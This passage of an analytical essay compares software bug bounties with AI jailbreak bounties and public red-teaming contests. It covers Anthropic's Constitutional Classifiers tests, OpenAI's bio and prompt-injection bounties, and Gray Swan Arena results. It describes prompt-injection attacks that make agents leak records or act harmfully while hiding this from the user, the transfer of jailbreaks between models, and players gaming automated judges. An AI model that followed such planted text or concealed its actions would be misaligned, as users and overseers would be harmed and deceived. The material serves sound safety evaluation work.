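$$P_k \propto k^{-1.85}, \qquad R_k \propto k^{1.40}, \qquad U_k = P_k R_k \propto k^{-0.45}.$$

For a researcher who stays with one programme, the expected payoff $U_k$ at the tenth find is about 35% of what it was at the first. For one who moves between programmes, the payoff grows slowly, as $k^{0.19}$, and is about 55% higher at the tenth find than at the first. A researcher who wants money therefore has reason to keep switching programmes.

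As a result, vendors receive fewer reports as a programme ages. The rate of discovery declined roughly as $t^{-0.4}$, where $t$ is the time since launch, so a programme ten times as old received reports at about 40% of the rate. New programmes also drew researchers away from existing ones, which lost between one and two reports a month for each launch. But the number of flaws found grew slightly faster than the number of researchers $h$, as $h^{1.10}$, so a programme with twice as many researchers uncovered a little more than twice as many flaws.

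Maillart and colleagues conclude that vendors should spend more on recruiting newcomers than on keeping past winners, and should promote major updates as if they were new launches. The $h^{1.10}$ result supports this less than it appears to, because a vendor with a lot of buggy software will attract many researchers and also have many flaws to find. The correlation therefore doesn't show how many more flaws one extra researcher would find. The data also don't record how many hours people spent searching.

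### What happened when Google tripled its top reward

A sudden change in rewards is a better test of how researchers respond to money. In July 2024 Google raised the top reward in its main programme, which covers its online services, from $31,337 to $101,010. Rewards in that programme had barely changed since 2013. Wang and colleagues, most of them Google employees with access to its internal records, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after.

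Google's programme received about 37 confirmed vulnerabilities a month before it raised payments and about 50 a month afterwards. The paper estimates that doubling the average payment brings in only about 20% more vulnerabilities. The response was much stronger for Google's most important class of products, in which it received six flaws in the 18 months before the rise and 20 in the six months after.

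The number of newcomers hardly increased, but a small group of them was very productive, which fits the advice to recruit. Existing participants also found more of the most valuable flaws, which fits that advice less well. They evidently still had flaws to find, and higher payments made the harder targets worth their time. Six and 20 are small numbers, and Google's launch of a separate programme for its cloud products in October 2024 may have contributed to the increase.

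### What a bounty buys besides bugs

A bounty programme gives researchers permission to test whatever is in scope, so the vendor gets reports from people who would otherwise have kept quiet for fear of a lawsuit. Vendors can also recruit from the participants, and by 2013 Google and Mozilla had each hired at least three regular ones. Maillart and colleagues advise against making recruitment the purpose of a programme, as Uber did in 2016, because researchers who don't expect a job offer may lose interest.

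A bounty can also provide evidence of how much an attack costs. If a vendor offers $100,000 for a certain kind of flaw and nobody claims it, finding one may cost more than that. One proposal in the literature is to start with a reward $R_0$ and raise it steadily, so that after time $t$ it stands at

$$R(t) = R_0 + \epsilon t,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the rate of increase. The first person to report a flaw takes the reward, so nobody can wait too long without risking that a rival gets there first. The price at which someone finally reports gives a rough measure of how hard the flaw was to find.

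Google's experience is a reason to read such prices carefully, because an unclaimed reward may only mean that capable people were working on something better paid. Before July 2024, Google received a report of a flaw in its most important products about once every three months. A year later, it would have looked wrong to conclude from this that few flaws were left.

Vendors can also pay for flaws in a single layer of defence. Since 2020, Mozilla has offered bounties for bypassing a single Firefox protection, even if the researcher starts with privileged access inside the browser that a real attacker would first have to gain (*Bug Bounty Program Updates*, 2020). Mozilla previously rated many such findings as low or moderate severity, but it now pays for them as it would for a high-severity flaw, so it can repair one layer before anyone has found a way through all of them.

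### Low pay, exploit brokers and neglected security teams

Bounty work is badly paid for most people who try it. Finifter and colleagues found that it typically doesn't bring in a full-time salary, and the vast majority of newcomers to Google's programme never find a bug. Vendors spend time reading duplicate and rejected reports but don't pay for the hours that went into them, which is part of why bounties look cheap next to salaries. Defenders of bounties can reply that participation is voluntary and that many people do it to learn or alongside another job. That answers the complaint about fairness better than it answers the practical problem that skilled people can sell their work to somebody else.

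An exploit broker buys working exploits and resells them, often to governments that want the flaws to stay unpatched. Finifter and colleagues had already described underground prices as "far higher" than bounties. In 2024, the broker Crowdfense offered up to $3 million for an exploit against Chrome, while Google's top reward for a Chrome flaw was $250,000.

Vendors don't have to match these prices to make a bounty worthwhile. A broker wants a complete and reliable attack, which may take several flaws and months of work, and wants the seller to keep it secret. Most of the flaws that earned $500 from Google would have been worth nothing to a broker. Some researchers would refuse to sell to a broker at any price. For those who might, Maillart and colleagues recommend making bounties quick and predictable, since selling on the black market is uncertain. Apple has also moved closer to brokers'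 prices, doubling its top reward to $2 million in October 2025 for attacks as sophisticated as those of commercial spyware.

Bounties can also make a flaw that a broker holds worthless, if a researcher happens to report the same flaw and it gets patched. Atefi and colleagues found that about 9% of the flaws in stable releases of each browser had been reported independently by more than one person. The overlap with attackers could be larger, because attackers don't report what they find and people usually stop looking for a flaw once it is patched. Still, bounties probably remove only some of the flaws that brokers hold.

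Google and Mozilla kept looking for bugs themselves while they paid bounties. Employees filed 52% of the Chromium reports and 70% of the Firefox ones. But both already had strong security teams. Another vendor may use a bounty in place of internal security work, and if it has no such team, it may collect reports that nobody has time to fix. Microsoft long argued that paying per bug was not the best use of its money. When it started its own programme in June 2013, it offered its largest reward, $100,000, for new ways around the defences built into Windows.

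### OpenAI's security bounty

AI developers also run ordinary software, and OpenAI has paid people who report flaws in its software since April 2023. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* reports that the company raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, after rewarding 209 submissions in about two years. Actual payments could be much lower, and Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* reports that Parameter Labs received $5,000 for a flaw that let it read private chats.

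On 2 November 2026 OpenAI raised its rewards again. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, explains that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base payment of up to $30,000. The base payment for an exceptional one is still at most $100,000, so the headline figure comes entirely from new bonuses. The company multiplies the base by 1.30 for a flaw in a recently launched feature, by 1.15 for a high-quality report and, in its own example, by what works out as another 1.15 for a long-standing participant:

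$$\$100{,}000 \times 1.30 \times 1.15 \times 1.15 = \$171{,}925.$$

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that this is an illustration and that OpenAI has not paid anyone that amount. In another of the company's examples, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577. The higher figure equals the $30,000 base with the same three bonuses, so without them the reward would be at most $30,000.

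The loyalty bonus goes against Maillart and colleagues' advice to favour newcomers, although Google's veterans did respond to higher pay. The bonus for new features fits their advice better, since it sends people to code that few have examined. Besides paying bounties, OpenAI has its engineers use the company's own models to find vulnerabilities and test fixes, according to Pogorelec, and Clubic reports that researchers from the firm Cathedral Systems will work with them to look for flaws.

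Jailbreaks don't qualify for any of this money. OpenAI has a separate public bounty for safety problems, but Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward* (2026) reports that jailbreaks are out of scope there too, except in occasional private campaigns.

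## Bounties for jailbreaks: the Anthropic and OpenAI programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for some jailbreaks through private bounties. They mainly want universal jailbreaks that would help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* offered up to $15,000 for one in August 2024. Participants would attack an unreleased safeguard, so Anthropic could fix the flaws they found before the safeguard reached users.

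### How Constitutional Classifiers work

The safeguard was an early version of Constitutional Classifiers, which screen both what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content is allowed. In Anthropic's example, the rules permit a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. A language model then writes large numbers of prompts and answers, both allowed and forbidden. Anthropic translates and paraphrases these, rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on the result. It adds harmless queries to keep the classifiers from blocking too much. When a new kind of misuse appears, the company can change the rules and generate new training examples.

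One classifier reads the prompt, and another reads the answer while the model is still writing it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimates how likely it is that the complete answer will be harmful. The system cuts the answer off at the first token $t$ for which

$$p(\text{harmful} \mid x_1,\dots,x_t) > c,$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_t$ are the tokens so far and $c$ is a threshold that Anthropic chooses. A lower threshold stops more jailbreaks and also more harmless answers.

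### Two months by invitation and one week in public

According to Anthropic, the prototype was so strict that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical to release. Anthropic received 800 applications and used Claude 3 Opus, one of its own models, to score most of the applicants for effort, skill and ethics. It then invited 405 people to attack the prototype through HackerOne. Only 183 of them became active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

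Over two months, participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic graded their answers against a list of key points from the answers a model without safeguards gave to the same questions. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, though nine passed on more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five.

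Anthropic thinks even these figures overstate the attackers' success. Many high-scoring answers contained the terms listed in the rubric but too little detail to act on. Another report appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced it to a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic didn't count this against the classifiers, which is reasonable in a test of the method, but a real attacker would still have obtained the answers.

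The usual figure of "over 3,000 hours" for this test comes from the low end of an estimate that averaged 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies on participants' own reports of their time, which may be too high. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, almost all of it for partial successes. At the average estimate, that is about $20 an hour, so the work was poorly paid for most people, as bounty hunting for software flaws is.

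The public demo ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first question, so the count probably leaves out everyone who failed it. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the four teams earned $55,000 between them. One used a universal jailbreak, one used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal, and two used several different ones.

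The demo's classifiers were probably much less strict than the prototype. Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the demo's classifiers, but the updated chemical-weapons classifiers in its paper added very few refusals of ordinary traffic. The demo also drew different participants, since nobody had to apply, and the software bounties suggest that new participants find flaws that earlier ones miss.

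The rules also helped attackers. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer had passed and could keep trying, whereas those in the prototype test usually got one resubmission per report. A real attacker would have to test an answer by following its instructions, which is slower and more dangerous. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have updated them and investigated suspicious accounts.

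Luck could explain some of the difference as well. Suppose that universal jailbreaks turn up at random, at the demo's rate of one per 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in 4,720 hours is then

$$e^{-4720/3700} \approx 0.28,$$

so one universal jailbreak against none is weak evidence that the demo's system was easier to break. It is harder to put the four participants who cleared every question down to luck. But the prototype result counts only single reports, and two of those four had needed several jailbreaks.

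### What the later rounds found

In May 2025, Anthropic opened another invitation-only round, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of updated classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). On 22 May it moved the participants to its new model, Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Opus 4 as the first model the company released under stricter protections against catastrophic misuse.

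In January 2026 Anthropic published results for four versions of the classifiers. Its summary mentions one universal jailbreak of the first generation, whereas its paper reports four against a "last-generation" system. These counts seem to conflict, but they probably refer to different tests. The single jailbreak matches the February demo, while the four were found in a system that guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in the May round.

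That system judged prompts and answers separately, so it could miss an answer that was harmful only in light of the prompt. Anthropic replaced it with an exchange classifier, which reads the two together but needs about 50% more computing. The company then cut the cost by screening all traffic with a cheaper classifier and passing only suspicious exchanges to a better one. In the final version the first screen is a *probe*, a weighted sum of numbers that the model computes anyway while it writes. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic in a month-long trial. For those exchanges the system combines two scores:

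$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The paper calls a jailbreak high-risk if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The last column of the table shows how many jailbreaks did this for all eight.

| System | Attempts | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks | All eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
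| Last generation | 695,000 | 100 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 150 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 28 | 5 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 3.5 | 1 | 0 |

The paper corrects the zero for the two-stage version in a footnote. Experts working outside the bounty, whom the paper doesn't name, did find universal jailbreaks of that version, with substantial effort and automated tools. So the top prize went unclaimed after 569,000 attempts even though universal jailbreaks existed.

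The final version had far less testing, an estimated 1,736 hours. If people had attacked the last-generation system only 198,000 times, they would have found about 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none in about 32% of cases. They would have found at most one high-risk jailbreak in about 12% of cases. This estimate treats attempts as independent, which they aren't, but it shows that finding no universal jailbreaks in one test is weak evidence of robustness. However, participants in the last two tests received sample questions with their rubrics, which should have made their attempts more productive. The savings are clearer than the gain in robustness, since the final version uses a small fraction of the computing and refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

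Jailbreaks can also make a model worse at its task. Anthropic tested two on Claude Opus 4 with a set of hard science questions, and accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore receive wrong instructions. The gap between the two results worried Anthropic because it suggested that attackers could find jailbreaks that reduce accuracy less.

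### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI started its own biology bounty in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for its user. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all ten of its biological and chemical questions with a single prompt, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts. In September, *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes but required that the winning prompt not trigger moderation. This is a more realistic test, because an attacker who triggers moderation may lose their account.

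In April 2026 OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the challenge to five questions and limited it to the desktop version of its coding tool Codex. It still offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak but no longer listed a prize for using several prompts. On 9 July OpenAI (2026) made this round a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The programme covered both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 through 27 July, and only GPT-5.6 after that.

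None of these four announcements reports how many people took part, how often they tried or whether anyone won. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had won and it wanted to attract more skilled attackers, or because someone had won and it expected more jailbreaks to be found. Outsiders therefore can't treat the bounty as evidence that the safeguards work. Anthropic ran the tests and chose what to publish, but outsiders can at least criticise its figures.

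### How they differ from software bounties

Google paid for each valid Chrome flaw, including hundreds of minor ones, whereas the jailbreak bounties pay the top reward only for a universal technique. In the later rounds, Anthropic raised its maximum to $35,000 and paid less than before for attacks that answered fewer questions. It also added a 5% bonus for each especially detailed answer.

Anthropic pays most for universal jailbreaks because a novice building a weapon needs help with many steps. In an illustration from the 2025 paper, an attacker as good as the best participant in the prototype test has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of ten steps is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. A universal jailbreak would raise that chance close to certainty. The argument is weaker for an expert who is missing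 a single step, because a narrow jailbreak could be enough. Narrow jailbreaks earn little, so finders have less reason to look for them.

Unlike a software bounty, which covers a product, a jailbreak bounty covers a short list of questions, and the choice of questions affects the result. In the prototype test, more than 30 reports got past the classifiers on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. Anthropic later replaced four of its eight questions and gave participants the old ones for practice. A fixed list makes reports easy to compare but doesn't show how well a technique works on other dangerous questions.

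Both companies also choose who may take part. Mozilla accepts reports from almost anyone, but answers to the questions in these programmes could themselves be dangerous, which is a reason to vet participants. Vetting means fewer newcomers take part, and a non-participant who finds a jailbreak has no claim to a reward.

Grading jailbreaks gives a company more power than grading software flaws does. Google decides what a software flaw is worth, but a working exploit is hard to deny. Under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), Anthropic decides at its sole discretion, using an internal rubric, whether a jailbreak reveals enough to count. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers have a motive to underrate severity because they like to boast of surviving outside tests. They want developers to publish their grading criteria and ideally let an independent expert hear appeals.

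The full rubrics can't be public because they list what a good answer to a weapons question contains, and because the prototype test showed that people will tailor their submissions to the rubric. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask only for enough detail for an expert in the field to judge whether a submission qualifies. Anthropic has also been generous at times, paying the two demo participants who cleared all eight questions but qualified for neither advertised prize.

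Neither company promises in its bounty terms to fix what participants report. Mozilla doesn't either, but its finders may eventually publish, which puts pressure on it to fix the flaws. The jailbreak bounties remove that pressure because their confidentiality rules have no end date. Still, Anthropic developed its exchange classifier in response to two classes of jailbreak that attackers had found. That is a better outcome than blocking one reported prompt. It seems to have acted because its own policy requires adequate safeguards before it releases more capable models.

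Jailbreak bounties are lower than those for the worst software flaws. OpenAI's top payment for a universal biology jailbreak is half what it offers, before bonuses, for an exceptional flaw in its software. Pogorelec reports that when OpenAI raised its rates, it also topped up software bounties from the previous 30 days. Jailbreak finders may have fewer buyers than people with a Chrome exploit, although Anthropic pays contractors to watch forums and black markets for jailbreaks.

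### A rule that an attack must work half the time

OpenAI's public safety bounty, which began on 25 March 2026, covers prompt injection. An attack qualifies if planted text makes somebody's AI agent do something harmful or leak private data, and if this can be reproduced at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026).

The rule reduces triage work. An attack that succeeds half the time has a 94% chance of working at least once in four attempts. One that succeeds a tenth of the time needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance, and someone may have to judge each result. A threshold also keeps out reports of a single odd response that nobody sees again.

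But an attack's success rate is a poor measure of the harm it can do. An attacker can plant the same text where ten thousand agents will read it, so an attack that works 10% of the time would hijack about a thousand of them and still not meet the rule. An attack that works 60% of the time against one unusual set-up would meet it, even if it threatened almost nobody. In software, reproducibility mostly shows whether a flaw is real, but this rule also excludes real flaws that work only some of the time.

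The announcement doesn't specify how many attempts count, which matters for attacks near the threshold. In tests of ten attempts, an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% will fall short about 38% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% will pass about 37% of the time. A better rule might weigh the success rate against the number of people exposed and the damage to each, and require enough attempts to estimate the rate.

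OpenAI may also reward flaws outside its listed categories if they lead directly to "user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Most jailbreaks meet neither condition, because they mainly harm third parties and rarely have a one-step fix. The bounty is designed for flaws that resemble software bugs. OpenAI handles the jailbreaks it pays for through its private programme, where participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

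### The dispute over non-disclosure agreements

Participants in Anthropic's current programme may disclose that it exists and that they take part. They need the company's consent to reveal the test questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". Anthropic may store and publish whatever they submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements cover all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

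Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that secrecy before a fix prevents serious harm, but they object to agreements that require permanent silence. Such agreements keep governments and the public from learning how often safeguards fail and how long repairs take. They may also prevent a participant from warning another developer whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign such an agreement to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, perhaps for no pay. Some capable people may refuse to take part, and they can still publish on social media, which the agreements are meant to prevent.

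The companies have a better case for continued secrecy than a software vendor does. Even after a fix, a description of the old technique can help attackers find a variant or use the original on another developer's model. This is a reason to withhold the prompts and the harmful answers, but it hardly applies to the number of successful reports or the time a fix took. Anthropic's January 2026 paper describes and illustrates two classes of jailbreak that beat the company's older classifiers. Anthropic evidently thinks some disclosure is safe after a fix, yet under its agreement a participant who found one of those jailbreaks would have needed permission to publish the same description.

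Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that agreements keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe their work in general terms once a fix exists or a set period has passed. Researchers could also inform governments and other affected developers. Anthropic already accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks without a non-disclosure agreement, which shows it can work with outsiders on looser terms. Biology may justify stricter terms, because a leaked weapons recipe can't be patched. A set period would also restore some of the leverage that deadlines give people who find software flaws, because the company would have to explain why a jailbreak reported months earlier still worked.

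## Public jailbreak competitions: from DEF CON to the Gray Swan Arena

A private bounty tests one developer's safeguards, and that developer decides how much outsiders learn about the results. A public competition lets many people attack several developers' models under the same rules, and the organiser usually publishes the scores.

Software has had such contests since 2007, when Pwn2Own began at a security conference in Vancouver. The Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, chooses the targets, such as a fully updated browser or phone, and offers a prize for each. A contestant gets a few tries within a short time limit. If the exploit works, the contestant wins the money and usually keeps the device. The Zero Day Initiative then reports the flaw to the vendor, which normally has 90 days to release a patch before the details become public.

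A contestant needs only one working exploit to win, because the vendor can rerun it to look for the cause. But a win is little evidence of how hard the target was to break, since a contestant may break a browser in seconds on stage after months of private preparation.

### Early AI contests and their trouble with judging

HackAPrompt, an online contest in 2023, collected more than 600,000 prompts aimed at three models. Players mostly tried to make a model print a set phrase, which a program could easily check for, but a success proved only that the model had printed something harmless. Shorter prompts also scored higher, which gave players a reason to resubmit one working prompt in ever shorter versions. The number of successes was therefore a poor guide to the number of different weaknesses.

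In August 2023, visitors to DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, could spend 50 minutes at a laptop attacking models from eight developers. Stormrae (2026), a company that runs its own contests, puts the turnout at about 2,500. Some tasks were easy to judge, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. Others involved getting a model to give a biased or false answer, and graders had to decide what counted as one.

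The organisers tried a formal flaw-report process at DEF CON in 2024. About 500 people examined OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sent reports to a panel from the institute. A report had to show that the model's documentation was wrong or incomplete, so one bad answer wasn't enough. The panel could pay a bounty and correct the documentation. By that standard, a hundred prompts that expose the same gap count as one flaw, much as Google merges bug reports with the same underlying cause. But somebody had to read every report, and correcting the documentation didn't make the model safer.

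### The 2025 agent challenge

Gray Swan, a security company that two Carnegie Mellon professors founded in 2023, runs an online platform for such contests called the Arena. Dziemian, one of the company's researchers, announced the Arena's first championship for 7 September 2024, with $40,000 in prizes. A much larger contest ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, as its main sponsor.

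*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the results. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The models acted as agents that could use simulated tools to carry out tasks. There were 44 scenarios, each with a job, a set of rules and a forbidden result. For example, a medical clerk agent must not disclose another patient's records. In some scenarios players wrote to the agent directly, and in others they could only plant text for it to read (prompt injection).

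Players didn't know which model they were attacking. A program checked for the forbidden action, or three language models voted on the result, and some scenarios used both methods. Players who disagreed could appeal to a stronger model and then to staff at UK AISI.

Gray Swan (2025) published success rates for all 22 models. The table shows nine of them, and its last column gives the number of attempts per success.

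| Model | Attempts | Successes | Success rate | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 110,089 | 1,613 | 1.47% | 68 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 118,905 | 1,918 | 1.61% | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 100,109 | 2,415 | 2.41% | 41 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 94,850 | 2,446 | 2.58% | 39 |
| Grok 2 | 83,715 | 3,470 | 4.15% | 24 |
| o3-mini | 72,599 | 3,073 | 4.23% | 24 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 63,831 | 3,029 | 4.75% | 21 |
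| Llama 3.1 405B | 57,382 | 3,380 | 5.89% | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76,228 | 4,951 | 6.49% | 15 |

Players broke every model in every scenario. The top five each finished with exactly 924 different breaks, out of at most 968 model-scenario pairs, so the organisers ranked them by speed. The tie suggests that they had broken everything they could score on. These players took longer to break the more robust models, but still broke them.

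Across all models, 3.5% of attempts succeeded. The paper also gives an average of 12.7% (5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for planted text) without explaining why it is so much higher. This average may count only the attempts that players submitted for judging. In a later Gray Swan contest, 3.2% of all attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8% of submissions. Comparing two contests therefore requires knowing which rate was reported for each.

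### Bigger models were not reliably safer

Zou and colleagues found little relation between a model's robustness and its size, capability or release date. GPT-4.5, about ten times as large as GPT-4o, was slightly easier to break. With more time to reason, Claude 3.7 Sonnet became slightly more robust and o3-mini slightly less. The differences between developers were larger, which suggests that training against attacks matters more than scale.

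Attacks also transferred between models, especially from robust ones to weaker ones. Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. To test transfer further, the researchers ran 4,700 successful attacks against 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios. Within 10 to 100 attacks, most failed in nearly every scenario. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini also failed this test, although neither had been in the contest. The test was harsh because every attack had already worked on some model, but a real attacker would also start with attacks that had worked before.

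### Later contests

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a late 2025 competition that covered only attacks made through planted text. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. The contest offered $40,000 in prizes, and its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

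Players broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, whereas every model in the spring contest had failed in every scenario. Some of that difference may be progress, but players made only about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, roughly a ninth as many as on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and hiding the attack made each success harder.

The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Transfer was even more lopsided than before. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. An attack reported against the most robust model is therefore likely to work on some rival models too. More capable models were again slightly harder to break, but with only 13 models the correlation (−0.31) could easily be due to chance.

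Other contests tested specific defences. Microsoft ran LLMail-Inject from December 2024 to February 2025 and describes its aims in *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) had people attack five defences. They paid $200 for the shortest successful prompt on each challenge, and a player could take the prize from another by finding a shorter one. Dziemian and colleagues cite that work as evidence that attackers can easily get past a defence with a reported attack success rate of 0% if they adapt to it.

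Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with a contest called Indirect Prompt Injection Black. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored its $300,000 in prizes. By August 2025, Gray Swan had awarded only slightly more than that across all its contests. The new contest tests models inside the agent software that customers use, according to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

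### What the failed attempts add

Software bounty programs count only reported flaws, so nobody knows how many people searched and found nothing. The Arena also records failed attempts, which gives a rough measure of effort. In the spring 2025 contest, players needed about four and a half times as many attempts per success against the best Claude model as against the weakest Llama model. Anthropic counted attempts in its bounties and public demo, but only for its own models.

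Time is another measure of effort. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that in 2024 players could often jailbreak open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though a skilled player could usually jailbreak one within about a day. Both measures average over people with very different luck. In Croft, *Agent Red-Teaming*, one of the top five players recalls spending several hours on one scenario with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then starting again with a different idea and succeeding in ten minutes.

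Competitions can also measure how much a safeguard inconveniences ordinary users. According to the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the spring contest set aside $10,000 for harmless requests that agents wrongly refused. But Gray Swan's list of success rates omits wrong refusals, so readers can't tell which models did well simply by refusing more requests of every kind.

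A contest prices attacks less accurately than a bounty does. The spring prizes averaged less than $3 per successful attack, but the organisers had fixed the total in advance, so the average would have been even lower if players had tried harder and succeeded more often.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that contests are also better than fixed benchmarks at showing how well defences hold up, since real attackers keep adapting to their targets. (CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, which helped judge the spring contest.) Automated attackers adapt too, and may overtake human players. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI rebuilt the late-2025 contest to test GPT-Red, a model it trains to attack its other models.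 According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%. But OpenAI keeps GPT-Red internal, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

### Why a success rate is not a safety rating

Many contest tasks are harmless, so it is safe to invite the public. In one scenario, players had to get a financial assistant to argue that cereal is a soup. Developers work much harder to prevent help with weapons than to keep an assistant on topic, so failures on harmless tasks are weak evidence about the safeguards that Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties test. Scenarios about leaked records and unauthorised payments are closer to the real danger, because a hijacked agent might do those things.

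Contest conditions also differ from those of a real attack. In late 2025, players could read the whole conversation before they planted their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers had some developers switch off the filters that normally protect their models. All of this helped the players, and Dziemian and colleagues treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But Gray Swan's rules for the spring contest banned automated tools, which real attackers can use.

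Contestants also don't lose their accounts for failed attempts. If, as in the earlier example, monitoring caught 1% of failures and closed the account each time, an attacker with the spring contest's success rates would break the weakest model before losing the account about 87% of the time, and the most robust one about 60% of the time. With unlimited attempts, the attacker would eventually break either model. So the contest understates the advantage of a robust model when its developer also watches for attacks. This doesn't apply to planted text, since someone can post it on a web page without an account with the developer.

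A small group also produces most of the data. In late 2025, the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96% for agents that use tools, but an interval that narrow is justified only if the attempts were nearly independent, and one person's attempts are usually variations on a few ideas. A different 50 people could have moved the result well outside that range. Fredrikson says that newer contests need more technical skill and that fewer people are both able and willing to take part.

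Automated judges make mistakes that players learn to exploit. In the spring contest, one task was to make an agent write in French against its instructions. A participant got it to repeat "week-end" 100 times, and the judge accepted this as French text of the required length. Zou and colleagues found other examples and used a stricter judge when choosing attacks for their benchmark. They don't estimate how many of the 62,000 successes were false.

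An attack that was correctly judged a success may still fail when repeated. When Dziemian and colleagues reran attacks against the models they had originally beaten, many failed, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. OpenAI's public safety bounty would presumably reject some attacks that scored in the contest, because of its 50% reproducibility rule.

Several sponsors had their own models in the contests. Software vendors have sponsored Pwn2Own too, but a working exploit is hard to dispute, whereas the ranking in an AI contest depends partly on choices about scenarios and settings. Anthropic proposed the late-2025 competition and advised on its design, and an Anthropic model came first. That doesn't make the result wrong, and Claude models had also come first in the spring contest, which Anthropic began sponsoring only after play had started (Gray Swan, *Google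 DeepMind and Anthropic Join as Agent Red-Teaming Challenge Sponsors*). But settings differed between models in the later contest. Most ran with thinking switched off, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came last, ran with it on.

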